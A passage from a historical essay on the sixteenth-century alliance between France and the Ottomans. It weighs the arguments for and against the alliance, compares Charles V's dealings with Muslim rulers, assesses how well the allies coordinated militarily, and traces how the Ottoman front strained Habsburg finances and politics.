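Charles replied that his own embassies were different because he told the pope beforehand and acted in defence of Christendom. On 25 February he wrote that he did not want to prevent Francis's dealings with the Turks, provided they did no harm to Christendom or to himself. This looks more like a restatement of canon law than the retreat Bourrilly describes, which he says forced Charles to drop his protests. Charles conceded trade and truces, which he could not forbid, but still objected to a military alliance, which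 he suspected.

The French story about trade convinced few people. Henry VIII smiled when he mentioned that a French ambassador was going to Constantinople for a merchants' truce. His minister Thomas Cromwell said that Francis would call on the devil as well as the Turk to recover Milan.

#### Self-defence

Guillaume du Bellay and his brother Jean, a cardinal and diplomat, argued that Francis was defending himself against an aggressor and could take help where he found it. Blaise de Monluc, the soldier who later wrote about the siege of Nice, said more bluntly in his memoirs that against an enemy one can make arrows out of any wood, and that he would call up the spirits of hell if they would help.

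The argument that the alliance was defensive is persuasive for 1525, when Francis was a prisoner and Charles was demanding Burgundy, and for 1536, when Charles invaded Provence. But Francis had invaded Savoy earlier in 1536, and in 1542 he declared war himself. He also wanted Ottoman help to conquer Milan, Genoa and Naples, which he regarded as his own property, but if that counts as defence, so does almost any war for an inherited claim.

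Even so, some Italians accepted part of the argument. The historian Paolo Giovio, whom later writers often treat as a Habsburg mouthpiece, wrote in 1542 that the friendship with Suleiman was partly excusable, because neither Venice nor the pope would help Francis contain Charles. He also warned Francis not to let Italians see turbans among the white crosses of the French army.

The French also argued that the Habsburgs had themselves provoked the sultan. Francis made this case in an open letter to Paul III, published in 1543 in answer to Charles's letters. He wrote that the Turks had no quarrel with Christians in general, only with Charles and Ferdinand, who had attacked the Zapolya family in Hungary. Pierre Danès, a scholar of Greek, defended Henry II along similar lines in an *Apologie* of 1551, the year after Charles's forces seized the North African town of Mahdia.

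The Habsburgs did fight for Hungary, but Suleiman had taken Belgrade before Ferdinand claimed the Hungarian crown. Francis also went much too far in his letter. He denied asking Suleiman to attack Christendom, and agreed that this would be a grievous sin, while Polin was in the East to bring Barbarossa's fleet to France.

#### Trade and the protection of Christians

In the same letter Francis claimed that his friendship with the sultan helped him protect Christ's tomb in Jerusalem and the Christians of the Ottoman Empire. Jean de Monluc, Blaise's brother and later the French envoy to the Porte, developed the point in a speech for the Venetian senate in 1543. He said that Barbarossa had spared Venice, the papal states, Genoa and Siena at the king's request, and that Barbarossa's men had behaved better than any Christian fleet.

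Barbarossa did leave Rome alone when he anchored at Ostia that June. The Italian writer Claudio Tolomei remarked that this was a new religion nobody had heard of. Being spared was a real benefit to the Romans, who remembered how Charles's unpaid troops had sacked their city in 1527. But Francis was taking credit for saving people from a fleet he had invited, and that fleet had not spared the people of Reggio. The claim about Jerusalem was also weak for his reign. Suleiman had refused to return a church there in 1528, and the religious article in La Forêt's draft covered only French subjects.

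The French defence became stronger after France obtained real capitulations. Bilici (2009), in *Les relations franco-ottomanes au XVIIe siècle*, quotes a defence by the former ambassador François Savary de Brèves. Brèves wrote that more than a thousand ships from Provence and Languedoc traded in the sultan's lands. He added that Spaniards, Italians and Flemings could trade there under the French flag, and that monks worshipped there almost as freely as in France. He also hoped that the friendship would eventually bring about the ruin of Islam. Bilici agrees with him about the importance of the trade. But trade was much less secure for Francis's merchants, and he did not need joint campaigns with the Ottomans to make it secure.

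#### The Bible

In 1544 François Sagon, a priest and poet, compared Francis to the wounded traveller in the parable of the Good Samaritan. Charles was the robber, and Suleiman was the Samaritan, the despised outsider who stopped to help when the traveller's own people passed by. The comparison was clever because Christ prefers the outsider's conduct to the priest's. But nothing in the parable corresponds to the Ottomans' enslavement of people from neighbouring lands.

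Jean de Monluc gave the Venetians a long list of biblical and historical cases in which rulers had taken help from people of another faith. He concluded that such alliances were praiseworthy as well as excusable. His list, like Distefano's medieval examples, showed that they were common, but it was weaker evidence that God approved of them. The closest biblical case is Asa, king of Judah, who paid the pagan king of Syria to attack the Israelites, his own kin. The attack worked, but a prophet told Asa that he had been foolish to rely on Syria instead of God.

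#### The freedom of princes

The boldest French argument was that a prince should be free to ally with another of any creed, as Étienne Dolet, a scholar and printer in Lyon, wrote in *Les Gestes de Françoys de Valois* (1543). In his letter to the pope, Francis defended this freedom by appealing to human nature. The Turks had a different faith and customs, he argued, but they were not another species, and all peoples had a right to communicate with each other. He claimed that Charles was trying to take this right away by attacking the alliance.

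This was the best of the French arguments, and Grotius later reached a similar general conclusion. It was unusually generous about Muslims for its time. But a right to talk and trade with the sultan does not imply a right to help him attack a third party, such as the duke of Savoy's subjects at Nice. Monluc partly saw this, since he claimed the freedom to ally across creeds only for defence, so the argument again depends on who was defending himself.

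The freedom was in any case for princes, not their subjects. In 1546 the French authorities burned Dolet in Paris for heresy.

### Did Charles do the same?

Dolet and Jean de Monluc answered that Charles had Muslim friends of his own. Dolet pointed to Persia and Tunis, while Monluc pointed to Charles's friendships with North African rulers and to Habsburg negotiations with the sultan himself.

Charles wrote to the shah of Persia in August 1525, not knowing that the shah had died the year before. In 1529 he sent an envoy, Jean de Balbi, to seek a common war against Suleiman. Charles had begun the correspondence before Frangipani reached Constantinople, so it was not originally a response to the French, although Distefano refers to a treaty of alliance between Charles and the shah and presents it as a response to Francis's agreement with the sultan. The distance was too great for the emperor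 and the shah to plan anything together.

Charles's settlement with Tunis was more practical. Under a treaty of 6 August 1535, his vassal Mulay Hassan freed the Christian slaves, let Christians live and worship in his lands, and promised to keep out corsairs. He also gave up La Goulette and agreed to provide 12,000 ducats towards its garrison and a gift of horses and falcons every year. Charles's soldiers had sacked Tunis even though it had surrendered, so its people had little reason to see him as a friend.

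| Ruler | Partner | What they did together | Whom it was aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis | Suleiman | Planned joint wars; besieged Nice | Charles and the duke of Savoy, both Catholics |
| Charles | The shah of Persia | Exchanged letters and envoys | The Ottomans, who were Muslims |
| Charles | Mulay Hassan | Made a treaty of vassalage | Barbarossa, a Muslim |
| Charles and Ferdinand | Suleiman | Negotiated truces; offered tribute for Hungary | Nobody |
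| Charles | Henry VIII | Invaded France | Francis, a Catholic |
| Charles | The German Protestants | Raised troops against France | Francis, a Catholic |

Charles's dealings with Persia and Tunis show that he had no objection to Muslims as such, but they do not answer the main charge against Francis, because Charles was not using either state to attack Christians. A strict canonist might have disliked both arrangements, but they were much less serious than the siege of Nice. Charles's talks with Suleiman do not help the French case either, since truces with infidels were lawful. His secret offers to Barbarossa, whom he publicly called an enemy of Christendom, are more embarrassing, though they were meant to weaken the sultan.

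Francis's defenders had a better parallel in Charles's use of Henry VIII and the German Protestants, who were outside the Church, to attack a Catholic king. Henry had broken with Rome, and the pope had excommunicated him. Paul III thought heretics were worse than infidels, because infidels had never known the true faith. By that standard, Charles's offence was at least as bad as Francis's. Charles himself seems to have had some doubts. When he left Spain to fight France in May 1543, he wrote to his son Philip that he was risking his life, his money and his reputation, and hoped he was not also risking his soul.

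### What it cost France

The alliance hurt Francis most clearly in Germany. The Diet, the assembly of the Empire's princes and cities, met at Speyer in early 1544, while Barbarossa's fleet was in Toulon. Charles asked Catholics and Protestants to put aside their differences and help him defeat first the sultan's ally and then the sultan. According to British History Online, the French link with the Turks made this appeal possible. The Diet voted him 24,000 infantry and 4,000 cavalry for six months. When Monluc asked for a safe-conduct to present the French case, the princes refused.

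The outrage helped, but the vote had other causes. The princes wanted Charles's protection against Suleiman, and he offered the Protestants relief from persecution in return. They had also just seen him crush the duke of Cleves, a French ally whom Francis failed to save. German Protestants had not always put Christendom first. In 1529, fifteen years before the vote, Philip of Hesse, one of their leaders, had regretted the Ottoman failure at Vienna and hoped for another attack.

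England's alliance with Charles owed less to the scandal, since Henry VIII and Charles concluded it on 11 February 1543, before Barbarossa sailed. They agreed to demand that Francis give up his alliance with the sultan and make good the damage it had done to Christendom. Charles promised to defend Henry against any attacker, including the pope, and the English text gave Henry his title as head of the Church in England.

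In January 1544, Charles V and Henry VIII planned to enter France by 20 July, according to British History Online's *Spain*. Charles would march on Paris through Champagne and Henry through Picardy, each with 25,000 infantry and 7,000 cavalry. Francis's alliance with the Turks gave Henry a respectable reason for war, but he would very probably have fought anyway because of his own quarrels with Francis over money and Scotland.

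Paul III disappointed Charles by refusing to condemn Francis's alliance with the sultan, though he denounced Charles's own alliance with Henry VIII at once and called Henry a son of Satan. In February 1543 he told Charles's ambassador that there was no proof of a joint campaign and that the Church did not judge hidden things. He added that Charles, Ferdinand and the king of Poland had all negotiated with the sultan, so he could not condemn one without condemning them all. His most serious reason was that Francis might leave the Church, as Henry had done.

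Paul used the argument about proof again that June, though it was absurd by then, with Suleiman's army in Belgrade and his fleet off Messina. Paul also feared Charles's power in Italy, and he was negotiating to buy Milan for his own family, the Farnese. He was secretly trying to organise an Italian league against Charles even while the Ottoman fleet wintered in Toulon.

The need to keep up appearances limited when Francis could attack Charles. It also kept him from openly gathering supplies for an Ottoman fleet, which would have given the pope the proof he claimed to lack. This may be one reason nothing was ready for Barbarossa in July 1543, though lack of money and ordinary disorganisation would explain it just as well.

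Beyond Speyer, the outrage had little effect. No crusade against France followed, and the Italian states did not unite behind Charles. Some Italians blamed him for bringing the Ottoman fleet to their coasts. Despite the promises made at Crépy, neither side gave up its partners. In the war of 1552, according to Rodríguez-Salgado, the French king had Suleiman, the pope and Protestant princes on his side, while Charles had Protestants and Muslims on his.

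### Did later historians invent the scandal?

Isom-Verhaaren argues in *Allies with the Infidel* that historians made the alliance seem much more shocking than it was. Vatin's review of her book, *Allies with the Infidels* (2012), summarises her explanation. Habsburg propaganda, especially Giovio's history, shaped the story that later writers inherited. French and Ottoman sources differed from this story, but French writers lost interest in them in the seventeenth century and preferred elegant prose to archives. When scholars returned to the documents in the nineteenth century, the Ottoman Empire was so weak that France's past need for its help seemed humiliating.

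Witzel had made a similar complaint in 1986. In his view, Victorian historians turned an old religious dislike of the Turks into a liberal one, with the Turk as the oppressor of freedom instead of the enemy of Christ. He also claimed that people had largely abandoned the idea of a Christian commonwealth by the sixteenth century, and that historians were judging Francis by a standard that no longer applied in his time.

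Vatin accepts much of Isom-Verhaaren's case but thinks she underestimates religion. He points out that Giovio wrote well, and that readers would not have believed him if they had found his arguments worthless. The French also answered the religious charge, which suggests that it was harming them. Vatin grants that Barbarossa's arrival at Marseille in 1543 caused more curiosity than terror, but he thinks cooperation with Muslims against Christians could still embarrass some people. He would add European sympathy for the Greek revolt against Ottoman rule as a factor in the nineteenth century.

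Vatin is more convincing than Witzel about the sixteenth century. If the Christian commonwealth had been a dead idea, as Witzel claims, Charles would not have based his case on it, and Francis would not have filled his reply with references to Christ's tomb and the duties of a Christian king. But Isom-Verhaaren is right that the loudest complaints came from people with something to gain. Henry VIII joked about the alliance in 1535 and went to war against it eight years later, and the pope excused in Francis what he condemned in Charles.

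Some of the best evidence that the embarrassment was real comes from the French themselves. Francis proudly defended the alliance in print in 1543, but when Martin du Bellay wrote his memoirs not long afterwards, he mentioned Barbarossa only briefly and left out almost everything else about the alliance, even though he attacked Charles for allying with heretics.

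## How much military coordination there was

French and Ottoman envoys discussed the war against Charles almost every year from 1534 to 1544. French and Ottoman forces fought side by side on a large scale for only about a month, at Nice in 1543. Whether the partners coordinated depends on which of these one has in mind, so it helps to separate four levels:

- Consultation: the partners exchange plans, warnings, supplies or money.
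- Campaigns in the same season: both attack Charles or his allies in the same months, knowing of each other's intentions, but each chooses its own target.
- An agreed common target: both send forces against a place or region they settled on beforehand.
- Forces fighting together: ships or troops from both sides take part in one operation.

### The record from 1534 to 1544

The table grades each year by what the partners did. If promises counted, nearly every year would score well.

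| Year | Agreed or proposed | What France did | What the Ottomans did | Result | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1534 | Barbarossa to attack Naples, then Africa | Stayed at peace | Raided Italy, took Tunis | A new Ottoman base, no French gain | Consultation |
| 1535 | Francis proposed attacks on Genoa, Sicily and Sardinia | Stayed neutral, warned Barbarossa | Fought Persia, lost Tunis | Charles gained Tunis | Consultation |
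| 1536 | Attacks on Lombardy and Naples | Invaded Savoy, defended Provence | Raided Calabria briefly | Charles failed in Provence | Same season, with one small joint raid |
| 1537 | The same, on a larger scale | Fought in Picardy, sent twelve galleys late | Landed in Apulia, besieged Corfu | Charles kept Milan and Naples | Same season |
| 1538 | No joint attack | Made a truce in June | Supplied French galleys, won at Preveza | No joint war | Consultation |
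| 1539 | No joint attack | Offered to mediate | Retook Castelnuovo | No joint war | Consultation |
| 1540 | A renewed understanding against Charles | Stayed at peace | Made peace with Venice | Venice left Charles's league | Consultation |
| 1541 | A joint war, still under discussion | Sent troops to Piedmont, stayed at peace | Took Buda | Rincón's death delayed the plan | Consultation |
| 1542 | An Ottoman fleet in the west, armies in Hungary and the Low Countries | Attacked the Low Countries and Perpignan | Sent no fleet, defended Pest | The French attacks failed | Consultation |
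| 1543 | The fleet, a year late | Joined the siege of Nice | Sent 110 galleys, took three Hungarian fortresses | The town of Nice fell but the citadel held | Fighting together |
| 1544 | A spring campaign by the fleet and a French army | Won at Ceresole, sent the fleet no army | Raided Spain and Italy, took two Hungarian fortresses | Francis made peace in September | Same season |

In seven of the eleven years, the partners did no more than consult. In three they campaigned in the same season, and in one they fought together on a serious scale. They had a plan in 1537, but most of the French forces were elsewhere. In 1543 their forces met, but Francis chose the target only after Barbarossa had arrived.

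Some of the grades are debatable. For 1534, Ursu believes the talks at Aleppo produced a definite agreement about Barbarossa's voyage, after which Suleiman gave Barbarossa 600,000 ducats and a hundred ships. This account comes from Ludovico Gritti, the sultan's agent for Hungary, who told it to a Habsburg envoy. As Witzel points out, Gritti wanted Suleiman to drop the French alliance and pay more attention to Hungary. He therefore had a reason to make the alliance sound threatening. Even if his account was right, France sent nothing.

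The joint raid of 1536 was very small. Saint-Blancard's twelve galleys joined seven vessels from Algiers. The combined fleet failed to take a tower on Ibiza, then raided the Spanish coast between Tortosa and Collioure.

Coordination in 1542 is the hardest to judge. While the French were attacking, a German army under Joachim of Brandenburg tried to retake Buda, and the Ottomans fought it off. Both partners were at war with the Habsburgs at the same time, but the Ottomans were defending themselves, and the fleet that Francis's plan depended on never sailed.

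The 1543 campaigns were timed much better than the muddle at Nice suggests. By Ursu's dates, Suleiman took Esztergom on 10 August, the day the siege of Nice began, and Székesfehérvár on 4 September, four days before it ended. For those four weeks the Habsburgs and their allies faced Ottoman sieges at both ends of their lands. This was partly by design, since the two courts had agreed on a war in Hungary and a fleet in the west, but they could not have planned the exact dates.

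### French gunners in Hungary

Popular accounts put a French artillery unit with Suleiman's army in Hungary in 1543 and 1544, which would mean the allies fought together on land as well as at sea. Ursu also says there is proof that the army included French artillery, but his proof is one sentence in a September 1543 letter from Vienna. It reports the capture of a gunner, one of several whom the king of France was said to have sent.

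The evidence for French gunners is one prisoner and a rumour. People in Vienna had good reason to believe the worst of Francis, and gunners often worked for whichever ruler paid them. Francis may well have sent a few, since it would have been a small favour to an ally who was lending him a fleet. But the letter does not mention a unit or French guns, and a few gunners would not change the grade for any year.

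### A plan took longer than a summer

Captain Polin's journey in 1542 shows how slowly the partners could make a plan. In popular accounts, he left Constantinople with the sultan's offer on 15 February and reached the French court at Blois on 8 March, after a winter journey of 21 days and more than 2,000 kilometres.

Polin cannot have left Constantinople on 15 February. Ursu places him in Venice on 19 February, relying on a letter that the French ambassador there wrote on 23 February, and nobody could make that journey in four days. Rincón had needed 47 days in the winter of 1540 to 1541. The ambassador had also told the king on 12 February that the sultan had granted Polin a hundred galleys, so the audience must have taken place some weeks earlier. Polin probably left in January. If 15 February is a slip for 15 January, he took 35 days to reach Venice, which was fast but believable for a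 man famous for travelling quickly.

The table below adds up the time from the sultan's offer to the fleet's arrival off France. Polin received his powers on 16 March, eight days after reaching court. The voyage figure is the time the fleet took in 1543, from 16 May to 5 July. The sixty days for fitting out are a guess, and probably a low one for 150 galleys.

| Stage | Days, using the popular date | Days, if Polin left on 15 January |
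|---|---|---|
| Polin's journey to the French court | 21 | 52 |
| The king's reply | 8 | 8 |
| Polin's return to Constantinople | 21 | 52 |
| Fitting out the fleet | 60 | 60 |
| The voyage to France | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 222 |
| Fleet arrives | 25 July | 25 August |

Galleys could normally campaign from April to October, a season of 214 days. On the more likely dates, one exchange of messages followed by one voyage took longer. To be home by the end of October, a fleet also had to leave French waters by about 11 September. That would have left it seven weeks to fight if Polin had travelled impossibly fast, and about two and a half weeks otherwise.

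In fact he was slower. According to popular accounts, he waited in Venice until 9 May for a galley to take him east. At the same speeds, the fleet would then have reached France on 1 October.

The partners could save time only by agreeing on a plan in the autumn, fitting out the fleet over the winter and sending it in May. They came close to this for 1543. A French envoy, André de Montalembert, is supposed to have brought back a promise in 1542 that Suleiman would send twice the force the following year. But on this timetable they had to fix the plan eight or nine months ahead, and Charles could do a great deal in that time. Distance therefore explains the missing fleet of 1542 very well, but not why Francis had nothing ready in July 1543 after a whole winter to prepare.

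### Water, bread and harbours

Galleys spent much of the season travelling. With a voyage of fifty days each way, a fleet that left in mid-May had about ten weeks in French waters. In 1543 the allies used 36 of their 68 days there before they began the siege.

Supplies limited the fleet even more than the calendar did. If a galley carried 250 men and each drank only two litres a day, it needed half a tonne of water daily, or seven tonnes for two weeks. By Polin's figures, each man also ate about two pounds of biscuit a day, so a fifty-day voyage required 25,000 pounds per galley, on a ship with almost no hold. At the same water ration, a force of 30,000 men needed 60 tonnes a day, and had to find it at places where so many ships could land.

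The Ottoman fleet could not sail straight to France. It had to follow the coast of southern Italy, where Charles's subjects would not sell it anything, so it raided on the way partly to get supplies, which took time. Sailing ships could carry far more food, but they depended on the wind, and the supply ships had already kept Suleiman's army waiting at Vlorë in 1537.

Once the Ottoman fleet arrived, it could fight only as long as the French fed it. An army that ran short of food could live off the country for a while, but a galley fleet that did so in Provence would have been plundering its host. Francis's failure to stock a harbour in 1543 was therefore much more serious than an ordinary supply lapse.

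Witzel is more forgiving, arguing that few western armies of the time were well supplied and that the Ottomans were used to better. The comparison is fair, but Francis had been promising the food since 1535. Witzel adds that the Ottomans concluded, on Barbarossa's advice, that the French could not properly support the Ottoman fleet so far from home.

### Who gave the orders

Francis and Suleiman never created a joint command. In 1537 Suleiman led his own army, and his brother-in-law Lutfi Pasha shared command of the fleet with Barbarossa. The senior Frenchman with them was La Forêt, who had no troops.

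Ursu writes that Suleiman meant to put the fleet of 1542 under Polin's command. But in 1543 Barbarossa took his instructions from Francis, who was several hundred kilometres away, and 30,000 men had to wait and be fed each time Polin rode to court for a decision. Francis named Polin captain-general of the fleet in the Levant only on 23 April 1544, when Barbarossa was already preparing to leave.

A single commander on the scene with authority over both fleets might have begun the siege of Nice sooner. But Barbarossa was the most experienced admiral in the Mediterranean and had several times as many galleys as the French. He probably would not have taken orders from a French captain, and Francis probably would not have let an Ottoman admiral command French nobles. Allies in this position usually relied on a council of war, but a council needed a plan to discuss.

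### Different targets

Francis wanted Milan, which is inland, so the Ottoman fleet could only threaten Genoa or stop Spanish troops at sea. Suleiman's army could easily reach only Hungary, and Barbarossa wanted Tunis. Genoa was the one target that might have suited everybody, and Francis had proposed it in 1535, but by 1544 he was protecting it in the hope of a loan.

Witzel defends Francis against the charge that he ignored the common target in 1537. In his account, Francis opened his campaign in the north in March and overran the county of Saint-Pol. On 6 May he halted the advance, left 10,000 men behind and prepared to send the rest south to attack Genoa. Then Mary of Hungary, Charles's sister and regent in the Low Countries, counter-attacked and besieged the fortress of Thérouanne. The French could not leave until she asked for a truce at the end of July.

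This makes Francis look more careless than faithless. He may have meant to be in Italy by summer, but two months before the Ottoman army was due to march, he started a war against a capable opponent at the far end of his kingdom. He then could not end it when he wanted.

Ursu attributes the quarrel of 1544 to a difference in outlook: Barbarossa saw war as a business and wanted French troops to join his raids, whereas Francis, as a western king, would not lower himself to plundering. Polin gave a simpler reason in a letter that March, writing that the king could not afford the army. French troops had also plundered many towns in Italy, which weakens Ursu's contrast between western and oriental warfare.

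### Suleiman's other wars

Between 1534 and 1544 Suleiman led his army against Persia, Moldavia and Hungary as well as towards Italy. The Persian war harmed the French plans most, because it kept him in Asia throughout 1535, the year La Forêt's proposals were meant for. In 1538 he was in Moldavia, punishing a prince who had sided with Ferdinand. He marched into Hungary in 1541 and again in 1543.

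Francis had opposed a Hungarian campaign in 1535, but by 1542 he had accepted one as part of the bargain. Suleiman could campaign in Hungary and still send a fleet west, as he did in 1543, because the army and the fleet used different men and routes. But a Hungarian campaign took up the main Ottoman army. After 1537 Suleiman never again brought that army to the Adriatic for Francis, so the French had to do any serious fighting on land in Italy themselves.

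### Henry II and Corsica

Henry II, who succeeded his father in 1547, kept Suleiman as an ally and relied on some of the same people. In 1550 Doria captured the North African port of Mahdia for Charles. According to Witzel, Suleiman then sent the French ambassador, d'Aramon, home to discuss a joint strategy. Polin, now baron de la Garde, commanded the French galleys. One of the Ottoman commanders was Turgut, the corsair whom Barbarossa had ransomed from the Dorias in 1544.

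Their first attempt failed because of bad timing, a familiar problem. In the summer of 1552 about a hundred Ottoman galleys came west with three French ones under d'Aramon. They were to meet La Garde's fleet and some troops under the prince of Salerno, an exile from Naples. On 5 August the Ottoman fleet defeated Doria near the island of Ponza and captured seven of his galleys. It waited near Naples until the 10th and then left for the east. La Garde arrived a week later with soldiers and 25 galleys.

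La Garde followed the Ottomans to Chios, in the Aegean, and spent the winter with them instead of going home. This reversed the arrangement at Toulon and was much more sensible, because a smaller French fleet was easier to feed than a large Ottoman one and the two could set out together in the spring. On 1 February 1553 the two governments also signed a treaty on naval cooperation, which was more than Francis had ever got in writing.

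That summer the combined fleet raided Naples, Sicily and Elba, and in August it carried French troops from Italy to Corsica, which belonged to Genoa. Attacking an island helped because ships could cut off relief, which they could not do at Nice. Within weeks the allies had taken most of the ports, including strongly fortified Bonifacio, though Calvi held out.

In 1553 the partners reached all four levels of coordination, and France gained territory that it still partly held six years later. By the measure used here, the Corsican campaign was the high point of their cooperation, because the allies took and held territory there. Witzel instead chooses the winter in Toulon, which the fleet mostly spent waiting.

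Coordination had clearly improved with practice, but the old limits remained. Turgut's fleet went home in the autumn, and Doria landed on Corsica that winter and recovered several towns. An Ottoman fleet came back in 1555 to help the French on Corsica and around Elba. In December 1557 Henry asked the Ottomans for money, saltpetre and 150 galleys. The fleet that arrived in 1558 achieved little for him beyond sacking Sorrento and raiding the Balearic Islands. Henry gave Corsica back to Genoa in the peace of 1559.

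### Slight coordination or a policy of containment?

Most verdicts on the alliance under Francis are as harsh as History Today's. Even Ursu, who admired the alliance, wrote of the "anarchie" ("anarchy") in the partners' cooperation in 1537. The table supports these verdicts. It shows one month of serious joint fighting in eleven years and a siege that failed to take the citadel.

Witzel disagrees about the partners' aims. He argues that the French kings and the sultans followed a general policy of containment, in which the alliance was one of several tools for stopping the Habsburgs from growing stronger. As evidence, he claims that after 1525 neither went to war with the Habsburgs without first seeking the other's goodwill and support. On this view, a missed rendezvous matters less, because the French and Ottomans could contain the Habsburgs without their forces ever meeting.

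His claim fits Francis fairly well, since he sent an envoy or a request before each of his wars with Charles from 1536 on. It also fits Suleiman in 1540, when he sent Rincón to France to urge an attack on Charles while he himself marched against Ferdinand. It does not fit 1532, when Suleiman set out for Hungary before he heard from Francis and then refused to turn back.

The word "policy" also makes the partners sound steadier than they were. Francis spent 1538 to 1540 trying to win Milan from Charles through friendship. Witzel replies that Francis kept his ambassador in Constantinople throughout and did nothing to seriously harm his old allies. That is largely true, but it describes a king keeping his options open. If Charles had given him Milan, Francis might well have let the containment of Charles lapse.

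The two judgements may both be partly right because they concern different levels of coordination. The record of consultation is good, and it was unusual for two courts so far apart to keep talking through so many disappointments. The partners also understood the value of fighting separately. In September 1541 Francis wanted Suleiman to know that French preparations had drawn off the army Charles meant for Hungary. He was probably exaggerating, since Charles was about to sail for Algiers, but he clearly expected the sultan to count the diversion as help.

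The table therefore supports the harsher verdict on military coordination and a weaker version of Witzel's. Francis and Suleiman shared an enemy and usually told each other their plans against him, but they were much worse at carrying out those plans together. Francis needed joint action more than Suleiman did, because an attack on Hungary could serve the sultan's purposes without French troops, while Francis could not take Milan through correspondence alone.

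## What the Ottoman front did to Charles V

Francis hoped the Ottoman threat would force Charles to keep troops and money ready, even if Ottoman forces came late or not at all. Charles did spend heavily on fighting the Ottomans, but his three great expeditions against them, to Vienna in 1532, Tunis in 1535 and Algiers in 1541, all fell in years when he was at peace with France. When both enemies threatened him at once, he usually put France first.

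### Vienna in 1529 and 1532

Suleiman left Constantinople in May 1529 and began the siege of Vienna in September. The Imperial Diet had sent troops to help defend the city, but Charles was in Italy, fighting France's remaining allies. Tracy explains in *Europe Facing East in the Age of Ottoman Power* that a hostile Milan or Genoa would have endangered the route between Charles's northern and southern lands. Charles wrote to Ferdinand that keeping the French out of Italy was more important than saving Vienna.

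According to de Bunes Ibarra (2020) in *Juan de Rena and the Financing of the Tunis Campaign*, Charles had divided the Ottoman threat into two fronts, leaving the land war to his brother Ferdinand and taking the Mediterranean himself. Austria was therefore Ferdinand's responsibility, and an attack on it did not automatically draw Charles's army away from the French.

Ferdinand could not pay for the land war alone. His ordinary revenues were about two million ducats a year, while the Ottomans collected ten million in 1527. Charles sometimes helped. In 1526 he sent 100,000 gulden to support his brother's election as king of Hungary. But more often he advised Ferdinand to make peace with the sultan on the best terms he could get.

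Distance made this neglect less dangerous than it sounds. Vienna is roughly 950 miles from Constantinople. Tracy thinks no European army of the time could have marched that far, and puts the limit for a Habsburg army at about 350 miles. The Ottomans could, but the march used up most of their campaigning season, so Suleiman could threaten Vienna for only a few weeks in the autumn.

Charles made a much greater effort in 1532, when Suleiman marched on Vienna again. The sultan lost time besieging Kőszeg, a small fortress in western Hungary, and turned back when the autumn rains came. By then some 80,000 Spanish and imperial troops had come down the Danube to meet him. The Diet and Charles shared the cost, according to Tracy's lecture *The Habsburg Monarchy in Conflict with the Ottoman Empire, 1527–1593* (2015). When Charles learned he would not be fighting the sultan, he wanted to leave for Italy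 at once, but his advisers persuaded him that honour required him at least to enter Vienna.

The 1532 campaign kept a very large army far from France and Milan, but Francis was not at war and could not take advantage of it. An EBSCO encyclopedia entry calls it the decisive campaign that finally halted the Turkish advance into central Europe, which is hard to accept because Suleiman took Buda nine years later.

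### The price of Tunis

The Mediterranean front burdened Charles more directly, partly because he could not tell where a fleet would land. The Spanish chronicler Sandoval compared galleys to lightning, which people can see and hear without knowing where it will strike. When Barbarossa's fleet came west in 1534, Charles had to strengthen ports in Naples and Sicily and prepare defences in Spain.

De Bunes Ibarra quotes an estimate of what the recapture of Tunis cost, from Tracy's study of the emperor's war finance, *Emperor Charles V, Impresario of War* (2002):

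| Expense | Ducats |
|---|---|
| 24,000 infantry, June to October | 432,000 |
| Cavalry | 39,000 |
| Fifty galleys for five months | 125,000 |
| Food, officers' pay and 300 transport ships | 119,200 |
| The emperor's household for the year | 125,000 |
| Building and fitting out new ships | 236,452 |
| Total | 1,076,652 |

The total looks more exact than it is, because Tracy estimated two of the items in it. He calculated food and transport by adding a fifth to the items above them, and new ships by doubling what Charles spent at Barcelona. The economic historian Ramón Carande had earlier estimated the total at 1.5 million ducats, nearly 40 per cent higher. De Bunes Ibarra considers Tracy's and Carande's figures the best available, but warns that the surviving accounts cover only a small part of the fleet.

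Either figure is enough to pay for a great deal of fighting. Tracy puts the cost of infantry at 3.6 ducats per man per month, so 1,076,652 ducats would have paid the 25,000 foot soldiers Charles planned to lead into France in 1544 for about a year.

The French may have helped to raise the cost. Charles's spies reported that Barbarossa's fleet had powerful artillery, which was one reason Charles assembled so many heavy guns. His secretary Antoine Perrenin wrote that the army captured about 400 pieces at La Goulette. Some bore lilies, and others had the letters FF and a salamander, the French king's emblem. Perrenin was writing something close to an official history and would have been pleased to find French guns, but his details are specific and fit the secret help that Francis was giving Barbarossa that year.

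Spending a million ducats on Tunis did not necessarily leave Charles with a million less for fighting France. He paid for the Tunis campaign partly by seizing treasure from Peru, including money that belonged to merchants, religious houses and private individuals. He could have done the same for a French war, and when he ran short he usually borrowed. Macmillan's *Financing War*, a textbook account, puts the debt he accumulated over forty years at 37 million ducats. Borrowing on that scale weakened him in the long run, but it let him fight one enemy soon after paying to fight the other.

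The Habsburgs could raise some of the money they spent fighting the Ottomans only because of the Ottoman threat. By 1555 the Diet had voted 4.5 million gulden in special "Turk taxes" for the defence of Hungary. The German princes would hardly have given Charles the same sum to conquer Milan or invade Burgundy. So not all Habsburg spending against the Ottomans was diverted from the war against France.

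### The Nuremberg truce

Charles needed troops and money from the German princes, many of whom were Protestants. In 1530 the Diet gave them until the following April to return to the Catholic Church. Several princes and cities responded in 1531 by forming a defensive alliance, the Schmalkaldic League. Protestants were wary of paying for a Habsburg army that Charles might later use against them.

Suleiman's advance in 1532 forced Charles to compromise with the Protestants. At Nuremberg that July, he promised to suspend the religious lawsuits against them in the imperial court until a church council or another Diet could deal with the dispute. In return, the Protestants helped supply the army that went to Vienna. The truce was temporary and settled no question of doctrine, but Charles had to make further concessions in 1539, 1541 and 1544.

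According to the blog post *Süleyman the Magnificent Scares the West into Rising* (2007), the historian Diarmaid MacCulloch also stresses that Catholic rulers had to make such compromises to defend themselves against the Ottomans. The post adds that the Protestants did not particularly want toleration either, since they would have preferred to rule.

The immediate effect was bad for France. Francis had argued that an Ottoman attack on central Europe would unite the princes behind Charles, and Bourrilly stresses in the *Revue historique* (1901) that this happened in 1532.

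Events in 1534 support this argument. While the Ottomans were occupied with Persia that year, French agents helped Duke Ulrich recover Württemberg from the Habsburgs and encouraged the break-up of the Swabian League, a German alliance loyal to Austria. Francis gained more in Germany that year than he had from the Ottoman invasion of 1532.

The long-term effect was better for France. Charles's concessions gave the Protestant princes time to organise, and he did not go to war with them until 1546. They never became dependable French allies, but they remained a serious problem for Charles inside the Empire.

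### Iyigun's study of Ottoman wars and the Reformation

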